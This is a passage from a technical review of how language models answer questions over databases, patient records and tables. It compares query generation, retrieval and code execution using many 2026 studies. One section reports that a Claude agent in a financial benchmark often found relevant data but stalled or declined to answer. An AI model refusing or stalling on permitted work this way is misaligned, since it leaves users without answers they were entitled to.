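accuracy with failures = (1 − failure rate) × accuracy without failures

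For o4-mini and clinicians' wording, retrieval gives 0.64 × 0.51 = 0.33, and the query gives 0.91 × 0.39 = 0.35. Retrieval produced better answers when it produced any, but it failed on more than a third of the questions. (The final gap of 2 points is only about four questions, so it could easily be chance.)

Accuracy that counts failures is the better guide for choosing a hospital's design, because patients with long records need answers too. Leaving failures out also means that the two designs are scored on different questions. Retrieval drops the patients with the longest records, whose questions are probably the hardest, while query-first drops the questions for which the model wrote an invalid expression.

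Frew and colleagues included GPT-4.1-mini for its longer context window, and it had the lowest failure rate of the three models in retrieval. It is also the only model for which retrieval did better under both ways of counting. A larger window thus helps retrieval, while the query design barely uses the window.

Grading also differed. Query results had to match the reference exactly, while two of the researchers read and judged the free-text answers from retrieval. Exact matching is stricter, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to query-first.

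### Training a model to write queries

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, improved the query-first approach. Frew and colleagues trained three models on pairs of questions and FHIRPath queries, and report that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on new wordings rose from 27% to 79%.

Their detailed results imply a smaller gain. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 73% on clinicians' wording and 66% on patients', which averages to about 71% over the test set. All six figures in that row match those for GPT-4.1-mini, so one row may be a copying mistake. Either way, training made the model between two and three times as accurate, and much more accurate than every untrained model in either design.

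Most of this gain came from training on questions about just 10 patients, which brought GPT-4o-mini to 0.70 and 0.62. A tenfold increase to 100 patients added only 3 or 4 points, though Frew and colleagues expect more patients to help further.

The test questions were new wordings of templates seen in training, so a model could do well by recognizing the template and filling in the details. To address this, the researchers ran two harder tests. In one, they held back four whole templates, and all three models still improved on them. In the other, they held back five templates that need Locations or MedicationAdministrations (records of drugs given in hospital), two resource types absent from the training data. Accuracy on these fell after training, apparently because the models had lost some of their general knowledge of FHIR while learning the types in the examples.

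This is a serious limitation for a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model. The hospital would need training examples for every type of record its staff might ask about, and it would have to test any types it left out, because the fine-tuned model could do worse on them than the original.

### Dates and ambiguous words

Many of the errors that remained after training involved dates. For some fine-tuned models, up to 30% of wrong queries were correct except for the date filter. In one example, a patient's record ended in September 2137, and the question was when a doctor had last prescribed an intravenous drug "until last year". The model set the cutoff at the end of 2137 instead of 2136, so it returned a prescription from the wrong year.

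Many of GPT-4o-mini's queries differed from the reference only in their numbers. After the model was trained on 100 patients, 35% of its queries matched the reference text exactly, and 64% matched when all numbers were ignored. The numbers include doses, patient identifiers and dates, but Frew and colleagues attribute much of the difference to dates.

These errors occur because the model has to work out the date itself and write it into the query, while the database does the rest of the arithmetic.

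Some of the date errors are also debatable. For a question about events "since 10 years ago", asked on March 12, 2116, the model started counting on March 12, 2106. The reference query started on January 1, 2106. Most people would probably side with the model. (Both queries returned 1, so the model got credit anyway.)

Medication questions had a similar problem. For a question about how many times a patient was "given" a drug, the reference query counted prescriptions, but the model counted doses administered in the hospital and returned 0 instead of 4. For another about how often "I took" potassium chloride, the reference query counted administered doses, but the model counted prescriptions and returned 0 instead of 1. Anyone would find these readings hard to predict from the wording. In a third case, a patient asked how many medications had been issued to them. The model counted 1,442 prescriptions,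 but the reference answer was 258, the number of different drugs.

All of these queries ran without an error. A system could avoid some of the mistakes by asking the user what they meant, which a single-pass design cannot do.

### SQL or Python as the target language

A model can also translate the question into a Python program that reads the data from files. Two studies from 2026 compared this with SQL and got very different results.

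Hu and colleagues adapted 1,534 questions from BIRD. They exported the database tables to files, corrected many of the reference answers, and used pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, to write an equivalent of each SQL query.

Small models did worse in Python than in SQL. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters answered 53% of the questions correctly in SQL and 36% in Python. The strongest models did about equally well in both languages. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 62% and 64% in each.

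Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to how much each language leaves to the programmer. An SQL database has built-in rules for missing values and type conversion, and it plans the steps of the calculation itself. A Python program has to spell out more of this. Errors in the logic of the steps made up 17.5% of the failures in Python and 0.3% in SQL. The most common error, a wrong filter condition, accounted for roughly a third of failures in both languages.

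To see how much of the problem was missing knowledge, they ran an experiment in three steps. The model first read the question and asked for clarification of anything unclear. A second model, which could see the reference query, answered with hints in plain language. The first model then wrote its program. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | SQL | Python | SQL with hints | Python with hints |
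|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-7B | 61 | 53 | 71 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 60 | 73 | 72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63 | 63 | 80 | 73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Python matches SQL once hints supply the missing knowledge. That holds for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-Max the languages were level before the hints and SQL was 7 points ahead after them. One possible reason is that the hints came from the logic of the reference SQL query, which may be easier to turn back into SQL.

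The hints are also better than any real user could be expected to provide, because the model that produced them had access to the correct query. The experiment is good evidence that missing knowledge causes many of the errors in both languages, but it does not measure how much an ordinary clarifying question would help.

Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Analysis in the Wild* that models scored much higher with Python than with SQL. On 145 questions about government data, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.545 with Python and 0.241 with SQL, while GPT-4o scored 0.303 with Python and 0.145 with SQL. The SQL queries had more syntax errors and more often used the wrong column.

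The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Hu and colleagues | Hasegawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Database tables with declared types | Files from public data portals, averaging 210,000 rows |
| What the model sees | Table definitions and a hint | A summary of each column, with descriptions of the data |
| Original language of the questions' answers | SQL | Python |
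| Python compared with SQL | Level for strong models | 16 to 30 points ahead |

The data is probably part of the reason. Public files contain dates in various formats and numbers stored as text, such as "1,234,567". A program has to convert these before it can calculate with them, and pandas has convenient functions for that. Even in Python, conversion problems caused 23% of the errors that Hasegawa and colleagues found when they tested a more elaborate agent. BIRD's databases have messy values too, but their columns have declared types.

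The task itself may also favor Python. Hasegawa and colleagues had models write the candidate answers as Python programs, which human annotators then corrected. They scored text answers by exact match, so small differences in rounding or the order of results could count against SQL. BIRD's questions, by contrast, were written for SQL, and Hu and colleagues later converted them to Python. No model in either study scored more than 2 points higher in the other language than in the benchmark's original one.

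Hasegawa and colleagues compared the two languages on only two models, neither of which Hu and colleagues tested, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed. SQL is a reasonable choice for a well-maintained database with a clear schema, and Python for a folder of inconsistent files. Many teams won't have a choice, because their data is already in one form or the other.

### Graph queries for industrial maintenance

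*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) replaces direct tool use with generated queries. It uses AssetOpsBench, a set of maintenance tasks about a data center's cooling equipment. In the benchmark's standard setup, an agent calls tools that fetch documents, then reads and combines them itself. GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 tasks (65%) this way.

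Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the documents into a knowledge graph, which stores items such as machines, sensors and events, with typed links between them. The model then wrote queries in Cypher, a graph query language, and the graph database did the searching and counting. If a query caused an error, the model had one chance to fix it. GPT-4 now completed 114 tasks, or 82%, and two newer models completed 115 and 116.

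The schema description was crucial. In the first version, it listed the wrong property names, and the model copied them into its queries. That version completed only 55% of the tasks, fewer than the agent that read documents. Correct names, worked examples and the retry raised this to 78%, and further changes, including adding stored values to the prompt, brought it to 83%. The final version used GPT-4o, which could write the queries but needed an accurate description of the data.

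The 17-point improvement probably overstates the benefit of queries, because the 65% is a published score and the 82% comes from a different scoring program. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the benchmark's own criteria, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 for completing tasks, compared with the published 0.65 for the same model with documents. That comparison still used a different model as the judge. The graph version scored lower on data retrieval accuracy, at 0.51 against 0.77, which they attribute to forecasting tasks that no query can answer.

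They also revised their prompts between runs on the same 139 tasks, so the final version may work better on those tasks than on others. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers work for the company behind the graph database they used. They acknowledge changing the query language, prompts and data description along with the data store. An ordinary SQL database with equally good prompts might have done as well, but they did not test one.

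Their paper contains a small example of how easily a query can go wrong. It gives the question "How many events for CWC04009 in 2019?" and this query as the solution:

```
MATCH (e:Event) WHERE e.equipment_id = 'CWC04009'
RETURN count(e)
```

The query has no condition for the year, so it would count the machine's events from every year in the data.

### Text-to-SQL in late 2026

Models have become much better at writing SQL since the patient-record comparison of 2025. On the BIRD benchmark, where human experts score about 93%, the original GPT-4 scored 55% in 2023. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that in June 2026 Google's specialized system scored 80%, while the general models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73% and 71%.

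*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score was 82% by late August, and that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s. Zhu, Jin and colleagues also trained a single model to score above the human level, using expert-checked examples and a reward adjusted to the task. As with FHIRPath, training on good examples of the task was very effective.

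Many leaderboard scores don't measure a single query, because the entries use several steps to find relevant tables, write candidate queries and choose among them. BIRD's separate track for single trained models is closer to the design in this section, since it restricts complex preprocessing, retrieval and agent frameworks, according to Google Cloud. Small differences between scores mean little on either track, because *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) reports errors in about half of the BIRD labels audited.

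BIRD also gives the model a manageable schema and a hint. Company databases can be much harder to query. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* is built from such databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns, and a solution can take more than 100 lines of SQL. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 10% of its tasks, compared with 87% on the first Spider benchmark.

On the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the Snowflake database service, the best system had reached 90% by May 2026. The top entries are mostly agents, which can inspect the schema and test queries before choosing one. Older pipelines that wrote SQL with GPT-4o in a fixed series of steps scored between 0% and 2%, while GPT-4o in the benchmark's own agent framework scored 13%. With a schema this large, much of the difficulty is finding the right tables and columns, and a model that writes a single query has to choose them correctly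 without seeing the data first.

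## Placing retrieved records in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented prompting lets the model see the stored values before it answers, so it doesn't have to guess a hospital's local codes as it does when writing a one-shot query. But the model has to do all the filtering, counting and arithmetic by reading the retrieved records.

### From record to text

The simplest way to choose records is by type or by key, as Lee and colleagues' retriever does. Another common method, borrowed from document search, is text similarity. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the question too, then fetches the k records whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

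Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, tried this on database tables. They wrote out each row as a list of column names and values, fetched the 10 rows most similar to the question, and placed them in the prompt like this (the values are invented):

```
Data Point 1:
- School: Lincoln High
- AvgScrMath: 571

Data Point 2:
- School: Mission High
- AvgScrMath: 548
```

The question came next, and the model had to reply with a list of values and nothing else.

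Turning a table into text makes some questions harder than others. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find single cells in 750 tables. GPT-4o found the cell 68% of the time when the question described it, as in "What is the result on 20 August 1960", but only 26% of the time when the question gave just a row and column number. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 81% and 66%. The researchers suggest that models find a cell by matching words in the question to row and column headings, and handle the table's layout poorly. Most models also did worse with tables in HTML than in Markdown, a simpler text format.

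### Why similarity search suits passages

The answer to a question about a return policy is usually in one passage, which probably shares words with the question. The search succeeds if that passage is among the k it fetches, and a few extra passages do little harm. But to answer a question that asks for a count, the model needs every matching record. If R is the set of needed records, even a perfect search that fetches k records cannot have recall above k/|R|.

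Biswal and colleagues used a question about the races held at Sepang International Circuit, which hosted the Malaysian Grand Prix every year from 1999 to 2017. A search that returns 10 rows can find at most 10 of those 19 races, a recall of about 0.53. The model's answer listed only four of the races.

A larger k helps only if someone knows roughly how many records the question needs, and that number is hard to predict for patient records.

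Retrieving rows by their similarity to the question works poorly for ranking questions, such as which school has the highest longitude. The answer depends on comparing all the longitudes, and nothing in a single row's text shows that its value is the highest.

Records in the same table also look very similar. Two prescriptions may differ only in the date or the hospital stay, which determines whether they belong in the count. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) found a related problem in searches for whole tables, where only one of several near-duplicates could answer the question. Cutting each table to as little as a sixteenth of its rows, while keeping the rows with the answer, helped somewhat. Even then, none of the three embedding models ranked the right table first more than 26% of the time.

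If the software has the right value to filter on, an exact filter on a field such as a patient's ID is usually the better way to fetch structured records, because it does not return a near-duplicate in place of the right one.

### Fetching too little or too much

If the agent fetches too few records, it can miss one it needs, and the model cannot make up for this by reading the others carefully. Fetching more improves recall but adds records that the model must ignore. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, for example, the loop without code had higher recall but lower precision than the single pass.

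The extra records also take up space in the context window. At the average length of a FHIR resource, the median MIMIC patient's 94 prescriptions come to roughly 31,000 tokens. That nearly fills the 32,000-token window used in that experiment, so the separate documents that name the drugs would not fit.

Some systems retrieve a broad set of records and then trim it before passing it to the model. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) compared this with reading the whole table, using GPT-4o-mini on tables that fit in its context window. The model answered 58.1% of questions correctly when it read the whole table and 54.7% with Dater, an existing method that trims the table first. Dater also used about three times as many tokens.

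Always choosing whichever of the two methods gave the right answer would have scored 69.1%, though part of the gain comes from having two attempts. Trimming therefore corrected some answers and made others wrong, presumably by removing rows or columns that the model needed. When the researchers asked the model to choose a method in advance, it scored only 60.4%.

Their own system bases the choice on measurements of the model. It finds the model's accuracy on small tables of up to 2,048 tokens, then determines how long a table can get before accuracy is no longer reliably within 10 points of that level. Lookup questions have one limit, and questions that require sorting, ranking, aggregation or calculation have another. The model reads tables below the limit in full, and the system trims longer tables before the model reads them. If a table doesn't fit in the context window, a program processes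 it instead.

### Questions where the agent had every needed record

Lee and colleagues also examined how irrelevant records affect answers by grouping the questions on which o4-mini had perfect recall by precision. Correctness increased with precision for every agent design, but even in the highest-precision group it was "far from 100%".

They conclude that irrelevant records directly impair the model's ability to reason over the right ones. This is plausible, but the analysis shows only a correlation. Because their retriever cannot filter, precision depends mostly on the question and the patient. It is high when the patient has few records of the retrieved type or the question needs most of them, and such questions may be easier anyway. Isolating the effect would require asking the same question with and without the irrelevant records.

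The results by type of record suggest that precision alone is a poor predictor. These are o4-mini's scores in the loop without code:

| Resource needed | Precision | Recall | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Encounter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Procedure | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Location | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Observation | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Patient | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

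The model answered 92% of Procedure questions correctly, even though only about 1 in 8 of the fetched records was relevant. It got all seven Location questions right when about 1 in 31 records was relevant. It got none of the Patient questions right, where 1 in 100 was relevant.

The amount of retrieved text probably matters more than precision. Thirty-one short Location documents are easy to read through, but 100 documents of average length would overflow the 32,000-token window, and thousands of observations would overflow it by far more. Much of the apparent effect of precision could therefore come from the researchers' token limit, and a model with a larger window might do better on the same records.

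The 701 questions with no matching records could also distort the top group, because the software appears to have scored their retrieval as perfect. If Lee and colleagues left these questions in, all of them would fall into the top group and considerably lower its average for the loop without code.

### Adding text while the needed data stays the same

Experiments that change only the amount of surrounding text are better evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran a particularly clean one in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, although they used plain text instead of tables. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays between them, for a total length of up to 30,000 tokens.

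One of their tasks resembles a simple table question. The prompt gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of these right without filler, but its accuracy fell by 59% when filler lengthened the prompt to about 7,000 tokens. The model could still access the evidence, since its score for copying out the evidence and question word for word fell by only 8%.

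Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. Distraction by irrelevant content can't explain that last result. Some models were affected much less. GPT-4o and Gemini still got every sum right with 30,000 tokens of blank space, while Claude 3.5 lost most of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

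Asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant evidence before answering raised its score on another long-text benchmark by up to 4%. With structured data, the model would copy out the matching rows before counting them.

*NeedleInATable* reports a similar experiment with real tables. The researchers cropped tables to fixed sizes, from 8 rows by 8 columns to 32 by 32, and asked models for the cell at a given position. Each question required only one cell, but accuracy fell considerably as the tables grew. Models, including GPT-4o, did best on the first and last rows and worst in the middle.

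Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, started with an easy set of math questions with tables. The tables averaged fewer than 10 rows and 2 columns, and a model could answer 96.8% of the questions by reasoning in text. The researchers then extended the tables to as many as 5,000 rows and added unrelated columns. On these larger tables, an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained to write and call its own tools scored 57%, the best result among their small models.

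That drop is weak evidence about how well models read, because the scores also depend on how well they write tools. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.7% on the long tables with tools it had written itself and 38.8% with tools written by a smaller, trained model.

### When longer tables also mean more work

Lengthening a table can increase the amount of data needed to answer a question. For a count or an average over the whole table, the model has to process every added row. Several studies have found steep declines on such questions, but in most of them the workload probably grew with the length.

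*TQA-Bench* (2024) asked questions over several linked tables and sampled their rows to produce prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the tables grew, especially for aggregation and complex analysis. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) extended this to 128,000 tokens with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. At that length, the unmodified model scored 39.67%, and a version with an added component, trained on prompts of 8,000 tokens, scored 69.57%. The modified version had scored 92.67% at 16,000 tokens, so its accuracy also fell as the tables grew.

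*TableRoute* and *RUST-BENCH* (2025) both grouped existing tables by length. In *TableRoute*, accuracy on aggregation and arithmetic fell the most as tables got longer. In *RUST-BENCH*, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B fell steadily between 10,000 and 85,000 tokens, and more sharply beyond 35,000 to 50,000. These lengths are well within the models' stated context windows. Longer tables may also come with harder questions, so neither study isolates the effect of length.

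With documents, too, long prompts reduce accuracy more on counting and comparing than on simple lookups. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 92.3% at extracting facts from single documents and 75.5% at combining facts across documents, both with 128,000 tokens of text. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy at combining facts fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000.

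A model can get such a question wrong by misreading a record or by adding up its own readings incorrectly. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) separated the two by having models judge each item and then combine the judgments. Models sometimes judged every item correctly and still gave the wrong total. Better retrieval would not prevent that mistake. The *TableRoute* researchers found a similar mix when they examined 200 wrong answers on long tables:

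| First error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Matching the question to the wrong column or value | 31% |
| Computation | 28% |
| Failing to find the relevant evidence | 26% |
| Trimming the table or running a program | 11% |
| Other | 4% |

The sample includes answers from methods that trim tables or run programs, so not all of its errors are reading errors. Still, errors in computation and in finding evidence together make up more than half of the sample.

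Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may lose much less accuracy at the same prompt lengths. But they are also used on larger databases, and no context window can hold all of a big company's tables.

### Combining SQL with reading

Some questions need both a database's exact calculations and a model's ability to read. In 2024 Biswal and colleagues built TAG-Bench, a set of 80 such questions modified from the BIRD benchmark. Half require general knowledge not in the database, such as which cities are in Silicon Valley. The other half require judgment about text, such as which comments are the most sarcastic.

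They tested five methods with Llama 3.1 70B and scored 60 of the questions by exact match. The other 20 asked for summaries, which they compared informally. In *SEMA-SQL*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later expanded the set to 120 questions and tested the newer models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and a large Qwen3 model. They used GPT-5 to score the summaries and other subjective answers.

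| Method | 2024 score | 2026 scores, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search for 10 rows, then reading | 0% | Not tested |
| The same, with a model re-ranking the rows | 2% | Not tested |
| One SQL query gives the answer | 17% | 25–34% |
| SQL fetches rows, then the model reads them | 13% | Not tested |
| Experts write a pipeline for each question | 55% | 80–91% |
| A model writes the pipeline | Not tested | 77–89% |

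In a 2024 test, similarity search failed on every scored question. A single SQL query did a little better, but SQL cannot rank comments by sarcasm. Fetching rows with SQL and then having the model read them scored slightly lower than SQL alone, although it seems to combine the strengths of both methods. One reason is that the queries sometimes returned more rows than the model could process.

The experts' pipelines divide the work more carefully, using the model only for judgments that need outside knowledge and leaving sorting and counting to a program. To answer a question about the school with the highest longitude in Silicon Valley, the program first lists the distinct city names, and the model decides which cities on this short list are in Silicon Valley. The program then selects the schools in those cities, sorts them by longitude and takes the first.

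The comparison favors these pipelines, because experts who knew the database wrote one for each question, while the other methods were automatic. Biswal and colleagues also designed the questions to be hard to answer in SQL, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods handle ordinary counts and lookups. With only 60 scored questions, the 4-point difference between the two SQL methods amounts to two questions.

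By 2026, models could write such pipelines themselves. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Lin and colleagues' automatic system scored 89%, higher than the experts' pipelines did with the same model. With Qwen3, it scored 6 points lower than the version experts wrote with the programming library used in 2024. SQL alone still did poorly with all four models, so the division of labor was still necessary with the newer models.

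The automatic system reduces calls to the model by sending each distinct value only once, or by replacing the model's judgments with ordinary SQL. To find schools in the San Francisco Bay Area, it wrote a fixed list of counties into the query, which avoided 57 model calls. But the published list mistakenly includes Santa Cruz and omits Napa, according to the usual nine-county definition, and the database applies the list without checking it. Factual errors like this affected between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the model.

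### Access to the right source

A model can also fail because its tools never return the answer. Kim and Huang (2026) measured how much this matters for financial data in *FinRetrieval*. They tested 14 configurations of four models on 500 questions, each with a single number as the answer, such as a company's inventories at the end of a given year. Every agent could search the web, and some could also query a financial database with tools to find a company, list its available figures and fetch a value for a given period.

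The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with each model's extended reasoning mode off or on. (Gemini's cannot be turned off completely, so its "off" scores use a low setting.)

| Tools and reasoning mode | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web only, off | 23.0 | 51.2 | 64.0 | Not tested |
| Web only, on | 19.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | Not tested |
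| Database interface, off | 88.0 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| Database interface, on | 90.8 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 86.0 |

The paper's main result is that Claude Opus dropped from 90.8% to 19.8% without the interface, but this drop is unusually large. GPT-5.2 lost 18 points and Gemini 21, both with reasoning on. Claude's web search returned only short excerpts, while the other two could open full pages and read tables in PDF files, so the Claude agent may often not have seen the number it needed.

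On 55% of the questions, the Claude agent found relevant information but either kept searching until it ran out of time or declined to answer. Gemini did so less than 1% of the time. Kim and Huang attribute about 35 of the 71 points to this behavior rather than to the search tool. However, they did not test Claude with a tool that opens full pages, so they can't cleanly separate the two effects. Better excerpts might well have led Claude to answer more often.

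Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company that sells the database. They drew the questions and correct answers from that database, so the interface was certain to contain every answer, while the web might not have offered it in a usable form. They checked the automatic grader's rejections by hand only for the agents with the interface. This favored their product, but they corrected only 13 rejections, too few to matter much. The results show convincingly that an agent does better with a source that holds the answer in a searchable form, but not that Daloopa's database is better than another company's, or that an interface would help as much with questions it wasn't built to answer.

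An agent with the right source can still request the wrong record. Of the 46 errors that Claude Opus made with the interface and reasoning on, 29 involved the wrong period. Daloopa labels a financial year by the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". The agent asked for "2023FY" and got a real figure from the wrong year. The tool's description did not explain this convention clearly, and even a model that reads perfectly could not have detected the error from the number alone.

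## Why running code gives more correct answers

Adding a code interpreter raised the overall score for every model that Lee and colleagues tested, but their experiment does not show why. One possibility is that writing a program improves a model's reasoning, even if nothing runs the program, because the model has to name each quantity and put the steps in order. Another is that the model plans equally well in words but makes mistakes in carrying out the plan that an interpreter does not. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of how agents use code, favors the second explanation, arguing that models are often good at proposing steps but unreliable at doing the calculations.

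Whether the gain comes from writing code or from running it affects how to design an agent. If writing code is enough, a team could have the model reason in code without setting up a safe place to run it. If the gain comes from running the code, an interpreter will do little for questions where the hard part is knowing what to calculate.

### Program-aided prompting

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, introduced program-aided prompting. The usual method at the time was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in words before answering. Gao and colleagues instead gave the model a few worked examples in Python and left out the final answers. The model wrote a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter ran it. For a question about how many tablets remain in a box, the program might be (the example is invented):

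```
tablets_in_box = 60
tablets_taken = 3 * 14
answer = tablets_in_box - tablets_taken
```

These are the percentages of correct answers with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code:

| Task | Reasoning in words | Program, run by Python |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| The same problems with large numbers | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Questions about a small table of penguins | 79.2 | 93.3 |
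| Counting objects of one kind in a list | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The gain from running code was largest when the researchers replaced a number in each math problem with a random one of up to seven digits. They compared the model's reasoning in words on 25 problems before and after this change. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had kept its plan but made arithmetic errors.

Gao and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of writing a solution as code from the effect of running it. They gave the model similar Python examples with the answers included and had it state the result itself, without an interpreter. It solved 23.2% of the ordinary math problems, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the program.

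This supports the execution explanation, but the test was probably unfair to the model. The model's 23.2% is also far below the 65.6% it scored when reasoning in words. A model reasoning in words writes down each intermediate result. The number of tablets the patient took, 42, never appears in the program above, so a model that must answer right after the last line has to do all the arithmetic at once. A fairer test would let the model work through the program step by step.

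The form of the examples had some effect on how well the model wrote programs. When the researchers removed the comments from their examples and replaced meaningful variable names with random characters, accuracy on two tasks fell below that of reasoning in words. Comments and meaningful variable names make no difference to how Python runs a program, so they must have helped the model write it. An older model that was poor at coding also did better when reasoning in words than when writing programs.

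### The three-route experiment

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran the fairer test. They compared three ways, or routes, of solving the same problem:

| Route | The model writes | Who carries out the steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasoning in words, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then a walk through it in words | The model | 17.37% |
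| Executed code | The same Python program | Python | 48.84% |

Earlier comparisons mostly tested reasoning in words against executed code, which differ in both the form of the plan and what carries it out. Having the model simulate running the code makes it possible to test each difference separately. Comparing words with simulated code shows the effect of the plan's form, because the same model carries out the steps in both. The effect of the executor can then be measured by comparing simulated with executed code, since both use the same program.

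Simulating code instead of reasoning in words raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the program added 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71).

The experiment covered 40 tasks and 1,113 distinct problems in arithmetic, sorting, geometry, text matching, networks and optimization. Tong and colleagues ran every problem three times with each of six models: Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With every model, executed code scored at least 23 points higher than either reasoning in words or simulated code, and those two scored within 1.2 points of each other.

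The gain depends heavily on the task. Six hard optimization tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, account for more than half of the overall gap between simulated and executed code. Executing the Python code solved 69.7% of these problems, while having the models simulate it solved 16.8%. On basic arithmetic, the scores were 86.2% and 47.3%.

On five tasks that included sorting and scheduling, all three routes scored zero. Python can sort a list with a single command, so these scores suggest a problem with the answer format or the checking. The zeros lower all three averages but can't have caused the gap between them.

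### How often a simulation rescues a bad program

Running a program exactly has a drawback: if the program is wrong, the answer will normally be wrong too. A model that simulates the program might notice the mistake and answer correctly anyway. Tong and colleagues weigh the two effects with a short calculation, which uses these quantities:

- C is the event that the program gives the correct answer when Python runs it. Pr(C) is its probability, and Pr(not C) is the probability that the program gives a wrong answer or fails to run.
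- e_C is the probability that the model's simulation gives a wrong answer when the program is correct.
- r is the probability that the simulation gives the correct answer when the program is not.

Executed code is wrong exactly when the program is wrong. Simulated code is wrong when the model slips on a correct program or fails to rescue an incorrect one:

error when executed = Pr(not C)

error when simulated = Pr(C) × e_C + Pr(not C) × (1 − r)

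Subtracting the first line from the second cancels Pr(not C) and leaves the advantage of execution:

advantage = Pr(C) × e_C − Pr(not C) × r

The first term, 33.08%, is the share of all attempts in which Python was right and the simulation wrong. The second, 1.61%, is the share in which the reverse was true. The difference is 31.47 points, the gap in the table.

Pr(C) is 48.84%, so e_C is 33.08/48.84, or about 0.68; the models got the answer wrong about two times in three even when the program was correct. When the program was incorrect, they got the answer right only about 3% of the time (1.61/51.16). That 3% may overstate how often they corrected a program's mistakes, because a model could have ignored its program and solved the problem directly.

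Simulation gives more correct answers than execution when the share of questions it rescues from failed programs, Pr(not C) × r, is larger than the share it gets wrong despite a correct program, Pr(C) × e_C. With these programs, the models would have had to rescue about 65% of the failures at the same rate of slips, or simulate correct programs with an error rate below about 3.3% at the same rescue rate. Simulation is therefore most likely to do better on short calculations, where the model rarely slips, and on questions where programs often fail in ways that the model can notice.

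The same subtraction works for any two methods tested on the same questions. With o4-mini in a single turn, adding code reduced the number of correct answers on the 392 Encounter questions by 130, so the model must have answered at least 33% of them correctly by reading but incorrectly with code. The equivalent figure for the puzzles was 1.61%.

### Translating programs back into prose

Reasoning in words and simulating code scored nearly the same, which suggests that a program contains about as much useful reasoning as an explanation in words. Tong and colleagues tested this another way, by having a model translate its programs into prose, adding the prose to the question, and comparing the results with those from the model's original reasoning in words. Each model answered 1,000 sampled problems.

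Translated prose and the original reasoning both led to higher scores than the question alone, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, however, translated prose scored lower than the original reasoning at every setting they tried. The model scored 39.0% with only the question, 52.0% with prose translated using ten worked examples, and 56.5% with the original reasoning. In a separate run on a quarter of the data, with no worked examples for the translation, it scored 42.4% with translated prose and 55.7% with the original reasoning.

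The translations therefore lack something useful. It could be a better method or the intermediate results, which reasoning in words normally includes and a program does not. We can't tell which from this test. The near-tie in the main experiment is better evidence that form matters little.

Tong and colleagues also offer a proof for a simplified case. They split a piece of reasoning into a core, which determines the answer, and surface details such as wording or variable names. A linear predictor puts weights v on the surface details, and its expected squared error is

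error = error from the core + vᵀΣv

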